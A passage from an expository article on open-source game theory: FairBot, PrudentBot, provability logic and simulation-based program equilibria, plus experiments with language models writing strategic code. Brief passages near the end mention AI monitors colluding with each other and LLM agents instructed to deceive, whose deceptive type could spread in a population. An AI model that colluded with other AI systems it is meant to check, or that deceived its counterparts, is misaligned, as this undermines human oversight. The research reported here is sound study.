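If an agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it. A rank-0 agent considers only how its opponent treats it, so it cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot in this case. The two treat DefectBot differently, but only an agent of rank 1 or higher can check that. The theorem assumes that the agent's cooperation is provable, but FairBot cooperates only when PA has such a proof, so the theorem covers every case of mutual cooperation with FairBot.

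A reply to *Is there only one FairBot* lists the unexploitable rank-0 agents whose formulas have no nested boxes. There are just four, up to equivalence, and FairBot is the only one that cooperates with itself.

The theorem also rules out a more recent proposal. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the post's author suggested a PrudentBot that needs no third program and seems to test more directly whether the opponent responds to the agent. It cooperates if PA proves both that the opponent cooperates if the agent's own cooperation is provable, and that the opponent defects if the agent's own defection is provable. This rule mentions only the two players' moves against each other, and Barasz and colleagues show that an agent whose rule also refers to its own moves can always be rewritten without them. The proposed agent therefore has rank 0 and cannot do what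 PrudentBot does. The post's author found the fault by testing the agent against FairBot, and wrote that the problem "seems fatal".

### The program by Bárász and Herreshoff

Bárász and Herreshoff's program does this calculation for reasonably simple modal agents. It is written in Haskell and is public on GitHub under the name "provability". Bárász and colleagues used it as an additional check on the results in their paper.

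The program also helped them find PrudentBot. LaVictoire had earlier described Masquerade on LessWrong, a modal agent with nearly all the properties he wanted. It fails to cooperate with the original FairBot, though it cooperates with some more complicated versions. In Barasz and colleagues' post announcing the paper, LaVictoire writes that "we didn't find anything better" until they had the program. He doesn't describe the search itself, so it is unclear whether the program found PrudentBot or only made it quick to discard bad candidates. He adds that the same tools made general theorems about modal agents much easier to prove.

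The calculation is far quicker than the proof searches it replaces. When a reader asked how a real PrudentBot would perform, LaVictoire said he wouldn't enter a proof-searching agent in the programming tournament then under way, because it would run out of time before it found the proofs that Löb's theorem guarantees. He suggested that agents could first check whether the opponent is also written as a modal formula and, if so, calculate the result with possible worlds. Alternatively, the organiser could accept formulas as entries and do the calculation for everyone.

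In February 2015 Benja Fallenstein, another of the paper's authors, and Nate Soares of MIRI extended the program to a formal version of updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent chooses the output of its own decision procedure, taking into account everything that depends on that output, including other parties' predictions of it. The formal version goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the available actions. It takes the first action for which PA+ℓ (for a chosen level ℓ) proves that if the agent takes this action, this outcome follows. If it finds no such proof, it takes a default action set in advance.

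Fallenstein and Soares wrote their extension of the program quickly and did not guarantee that it was correct. They tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent takes either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one holding a small sum. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. In this version, the predictor fills the closed box exactly when PA proves that the agent will take only that box. The program computed that the agent takes its default action, whichever that is. The two researchers thought they had already proved a different answer on a whiteboard, but they rechecked their proof, found a mistake, and then proved the program's answer by hand.

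### How hard the calculation is, and newer software

Deciding whether an arbitrary formula is a theorem of GL is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows only as a power of the formula's length, but every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. *A primer on provability logic* says this "sounds pretty bad". It suggests that the formulas of interest may be too short for this to matter, since the evaluator handled all the paper's examples.

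Matches avoid the hard cases of GL because those cases involve free variables, and a match has none. Each boxed statement in the table changes truth value at most once, so the table stops changing after at most as many worlds as there are boxed statements, counting those in the side matches against third programs. Two agents with ten boxed statements between them need a table of at most eleven worlds.

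General-purpose provers for GL have improved recently. In *A Modular Proof of Semantic Completeness for Normal Systems beyond the Modal Cube* (2025), Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi present a library for the proof assistant HOL Light that covers GL and six other modal logics. The library either proves a given formula or builds a countermodel, an arrangement of worlds in which the formula fails. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025) describes the search used for GL, which breaks the formula down step by step according to its structure and, if it fails, supplies the countermodel. Given the formula stating that FairBot defects against DefectBot, such a tool should find that PA does not prove it and produce a single world with nothing below it, which is world 0 of the table.

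An earlier version of the HOL Light procedure could use exponential amounts of memory. Lyon and Taher give an algorithm that stays within the theoretical minimum for GL by building one branch of a proof at a time. It returns only a yes or a no, without a countermodel, because a countermodel can itself be exponentially large.

Robert Solovay showed that GL captures exactly the general laws that PA can prove about its own provability. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) wrote a proof of this theorem that the proof assistant Lean 4 can check, along with proofs of both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. They completed the proof of Solovay's theorem in April 2025 and, as far as they know, were the first to write a machine-checked one. Barasz and colleagues rely on one direction of the theorem, that PA can also prove whatever GL proves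 about a match.

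## Where the method stops, and what else has been tried

### Whether to defect against CooperateBot

Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot to FairBot because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates unconditionally. But they acknowledge that returning this cooperation, as FairBot does, might be a merit.

They reply that people anthropomorphise programs too readily, and give a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold can go out and infect other people or stay at home, and would rather stay at home. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak, but cold viruses hardly ever do this. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is CooperateBot. Cooperating would mean infecting one's friends in return for the virus not mutating, and nobody feels obliged to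 do that.

In the post announcing the paper, LaVictoire adds that an agent shouldn't make "concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on them". Anything in nature that doesn't predict the agent's move is in effect a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. But if a virus could predict its host's behaviour and adapt to it, negotiating with it might make sense. Also, someone who cares about the other party's welfare is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because that concern changes the payoffs. This removes much of the moral worry about betraying a trusting partner.

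The argument is weaker if other programs react to how an agent treats CooperateBot. A reader of the post described "pseudo tit-for-tat" programs. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each higher level simulates its opponent against the level below and copies the opponent's move. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so level 1 cooperates with FairBot, and so does every level above it. FairBot gets 2 points each time. PrudentBot gets 3 from level 0 but only 1 from each higher level. LaVictoire accepted the example but said he would still defect against CooperateBot unless he expected the higher levels to be more common than CooperateBots. His threshold is the break-even point for these payoffs, since PrudentBot gains one point over FairBot against each CooperateBot and loses one against each higher-level program.

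Another reader argued that tolerating CooperateBots is dangerous in an evolving population. Among FairBots, a CooperateBot scores as well as anyone else, so CooperateBots could multiply by chance until there are enough for DefectBots to exploit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) simulates populations of eight programs, including a FairBot with limited proofs. Programs with above-average scores become more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, and in most of them FairBot survived alongside CooperateBot and a tit-for-tat program. CooperateBots can therefore persist among FairBots, as the reader expected, but the model has no random mutation, so it doesn't test whether the population would later collapse.

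### Three obstacles to an optimal agent

No program can do as well as possible against every opponent, because for any program X someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. This argument does not rule out a best modal agent, since modal agents cannot single out a program by its text, but Bárász and colleagues found three other obstacles to one.

The first is that an agent's good play in one match can lower its score in another. TrollBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore gets 2 points from TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot, which sensibly defect against DefectBot, get 1. More generally, if two modal agents play differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

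A commenter on the announcement gave the example of UnfairBot, an agent that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent defects against it. No modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. PA would have to prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot and defects against UnfairBot, which is impossible because a modal agent makes the same move against every opponent at world 0.

JustBot illustrates the second obstacle. It cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same test, so the two always make the same move against the same opponent, but JustBot's test ignores how X treats JustBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code therefore gets 3 points against JustBot, which gets 0. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents respond only to behaviour and must treat JustBot as they treat FairBot, so they get at most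 2 points.

The third obstacle is the limited strength of a modal agent's proof system. WaitFairBot, whose rule includes a number K, defects at every world up to K in the table of worlds, and after that it cooperates as long as its opponent has cooperated from world K onwards. Up to world K it therefore looks just like DefectBot. If K is large enough, an agent that defects against DefectBot has settled on defection by then, so WaitFairBot defects in response and both get 1 point. Stronger axioms only raise the K needed to cause this failure. A FairBot that uses PA+N instead of PA cooperates with WaitFairBot if K is smaller than N, but not otherwise. Cooperating with such opponents by default doesn't solve the problem either, because LaVictoire points to a companion agent, WaitDefectBot, that looks the same for arbitrarily long and then defects.

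Barasz and colleagues still consider PrudentBot "good enough" for the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some of these agents will ignore predictions and others will respond to them sensibly, but a TrollBot or JustBot is unlikely to arise naturally. LaVictoire admitted that they had tried for a while to make this idea precise and failed. One reader suggested that TrollBots would die out in a population where high scorers reproduce. Another replied that people often punish strategies for arbitrary cultural reasons, so it is an empirical question how common such opponents are.

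### What the paper leaves open

A weaker standard of optimality may still be possible, and finding one is the first open problem in the paper. Barasz and colleagues suggest looking beyond modal agents to rules that refer to all possible opponents. For example, an agent might cooperate with an opponent Y if some formal system proves both that Y is unexploitable and that Y cooperates with the agent.

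The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious outcome for two reasonable programs to aim at, but a coordination game has several, and the players do well only if they pick the same one. Versions of FairBot and PrudentBot for other games turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem without solving it. Using probabilities instead of proofs also introduces bargaining. With three or more players, coalitions can form too. If three programs must divide a prize by majority vote and lose it if no majority agrees, any two can exclude the third from the prize.

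Duclaux and colleagues recently proved a conjecture by Critch and colleagues, that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates when the two meet with the same limit on proof length. Their proof uses a system in which "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable symbols, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. Swapping them in FairBot's rule gives CUPOD's rule, so either both programs find the proof they are looking for or neither does. If both did, CUPOD would defect even though FairBot had found a proof that CUPOD cooperates, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail whatever the limit, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

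PrudentBot is harder to adapt. For a FairBot with limit k to pass PrudentBot's DefectBot test, there must be a proof that the FairBot's own search against DefectBot fails. Without limits, PA+1 proves this. With limits, as Duclaux and colleagues explain, proving that the search fails depends on proving that the system contains no contradiction of up to about k symbols. Nobody knows whether that second proof can fit into about k symbols.

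### Simulating the opponent

The main alternative to proof is simulation. Simple simulators never finish when they meet each other, but Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way around this with a little randomness. The program is called ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability:

```
EpsilonFairBot(X):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run X against EpsilonFairBot
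        and make the same move as X
```

When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first again, and so on. At each step, the program has a probability ε of cooperating without simulating its opponent. The chain therefore eventually ends with a program that cooperates, and all the earlier ones copy it, so both players always cooperate. Each player needs 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

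An opponent that always defects gets 3 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise. Its average is

3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε,

which is less than the 2 points from cooperation if ε is below 1/2. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. An opponent that cooperates with probability p averages 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and if ε is below 1/2 this is highest when p is 1. Two copies of the program therefore form a program equilibrium. The bound on ε depends on the payoffs. With 4 points for exploiting a cooperator and 3 for mutual cooperation, for example, it is 2/3.

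A reader had proposed a similar program, MimicBot, in a comment on the 2013 announcement of the cooperation paper. LaVictoire liked it but noticed that it would run forever against an opponent that never halts. Another commenter suggested stopping the simulation after a fixed number of steps and then defecting.

| | FairBot with limited proofs | ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score against its own copy | 2, if the limit is large enough | 2 |
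| Score against CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| Score against DefectBot | 1 | 1 − ε on average |
| Running cost | Can grow exponentially with the length of the proof | 1/ε runs on average against its own copy |
| What it needs from the opponent | Code it can prove things about | Code it can run, and that halts |

Unlike FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot can be exploited, although its expected loss against DefectBot is only ε. Reducing ε makes the loss smaller but the chain of simulations longer. With ε at 0.001, a match between two copies takes each player 1,000 runs on average. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions long running times as a weakness of the program, but still describes simulation as more approachable than proving how an arbitrary program behaves.

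Simulation only requires running a program, so it also works on programs that are too complex to analyse. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

### When a prover meets a simulator

Programmers who choose different methods would gain little if their programs defected against each other. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot, which uses simulation, cooperate with each other.

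| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □E → F | FairBot's rule |
| 2 | F → E | The simulator either cooperates outright or copies FairBot |
| 3 | □E → E | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | E | Löb's theorem |

FairBot finds the proof of E and cooperates, and the simulator cooperates too.

The simulator cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot needs a small change. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. It cooperates with the simulator if θ is at most 1 − ε. For example, if θ is 0.95, it cooperates when ε is 0.05 but not when ε is 0.1. If θ is low enough, any two of FairBot, this PrudentBot, the simulator and Critch's "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates" agent form a cooperative equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

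### Simulation with more than two players

ε-grounded FairBot is hard to extend to three players. A program that simulates both opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is below 1/2, this is more than one, so the simulations can multiply without end. Simulating one opponent at random avoids this, but if that opponent defects, it may only be punishing the third player, and the program can't determine which of them to punish.

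Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as its round in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates all the programs in earlier rounds by running them on the sequence with some of the first numbers removed. The count falls with each level of simulation, so the process must end. Many of the simulations are duplicates, so if a program stores and reuses their results, its average running time grows only polynomially with 1/ε. Without storage, the average is infinite for small ε, even though the programs halt with probability 1.

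Cooper and colleagues used these programs to prove a "folk theorem", a type of game theory result about which payoffs players can sustain. The programs can make any achievable set of payoffs stable, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. This includes mutual cooperation in many games with three or more players. The theorem doesn't determine which of the many stable outcomes the players should choose, so the bargaining problem that Barasz and colleagues described remains.

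The result fails in general if each program has only its own private random numbers. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates who get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate's program can defect with probability 3/4 while ensuring that its simulated moves are either all cooperative or all defections. In a quarter of cases an opponent's simulation therefore shows only cooperation, even though the real program may defect. The deviating pirate averages at least 10 21/32 pieces however the others punish it, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. The full theorem does hold without shared randomness when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move.

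### Whether programs can read each other

Provers and simulators both need the opponent's actual source code. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, and answer, "In a word, no, not yet." They call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of the set-up, followed by the very long computations. They see only the slightest analogy between the set-up and people reading each other's intentions. They think governments and corporations might be closer, but don't consider the application straightforward even there. They claim to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible, but not that it is practical.

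Readers of the announcement asked what an agent should do if it can't work out its opponent's code. One suggested cooperating with very long programs by default, reasoning that a programmer who only wanted to defect wouldn't need a complicated program. Others answered that a defector could then disguise itself with pointless complexity, and LaVictoire agreed that such a policy would reward programs for being undecidable. A critic objected that PrudentBot in effect defects against anyone sufficiently smarter than itself. LaVictoire replied that a complicated program can still be easy to predict in a particular match. His example was a FairBot variant that searches in turn for proofs of cooperation and defection in stronger and stronger systems. Its general behaviour is very hard to determine, but it acts on the first proof it finds, so FairBot and PrudentBot can both establish that it cooperates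 with them.

Another commenter proposed that a program should carry a proof of its own good behaviour, so that its opponents only have to check the proof. This would remove much of the work of searching for one, but it doesn't guarantee that the code shown is the code that runs. A sceptic in the same discussion pointed out that a cheat could hide the malicious part in the hardware or the compiler.

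Mennen (2013), in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, reported on a tournament in which 21 programs could read each other's source code. The top three, which scored 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and played at random, with the winner leaning towards defection. With so few entries, this is weak evidence about which strategy is best, but the ability to read code wasn't enough to win.

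Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with partial information about each other. Each program receives a set of probabilities for which of eight programs it is facing. It cooperates if the programs it is willing to cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, which measures its caution. Transparency runs from 0, where the probabilities reveal nothing, to 1, where they identify the opponent exactly. In one set of simulations with α at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With α at 0.5 the threshold was only 0.14, but with α at 1 cooperation required full transparency.

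These thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about the unsolved question of proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, players still cooperate fully at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. A more general theorem in the same paper formalises the sceptic's worry about hidden code. If players can always swap in a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI systems that are supposed to check on each other, where cooperation would be collusion, so for them a high threshold is desirable.

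### Experiments with language models

Language models can read and write code without formal proofs. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as here, and found that the models defected throughout when the games were played once. The researchers then tried repeated play, reputations, binding contracts and a mediator to whom players could delegate their move. Contracts and mediation worked best. The mediator's plan is public and can depend on who else has delegated, so it works partly like a program that cooperates conditionally. Tewolde and colleagues did not test an exchange of source code.

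Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand strategic code, using 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time, and 84.2 per cent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. The models are no longer current, so newer ones may do better. Because CooperateBot's behaviour is fixed, the models never had to deal with two programs that each depend on the other in this test.

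In the second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds of a game, then rewrote them after seeing their opponent's code and the results. They repeated this cycle ten times. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their programs became simpler over time. The first versions inspected their opponents' code the most, while later versions did so much less and relied on the history of moves, as tit for tat does.

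Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which types would spread in a population where higher-scoring types grow. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the plain score-maximisers won from every starting mix. The Prisoner's Dilemma matches lasted ten rounds, so the agents could cooperate through ordinary reciprocity, which FairBot and PrudentBot cannot use.
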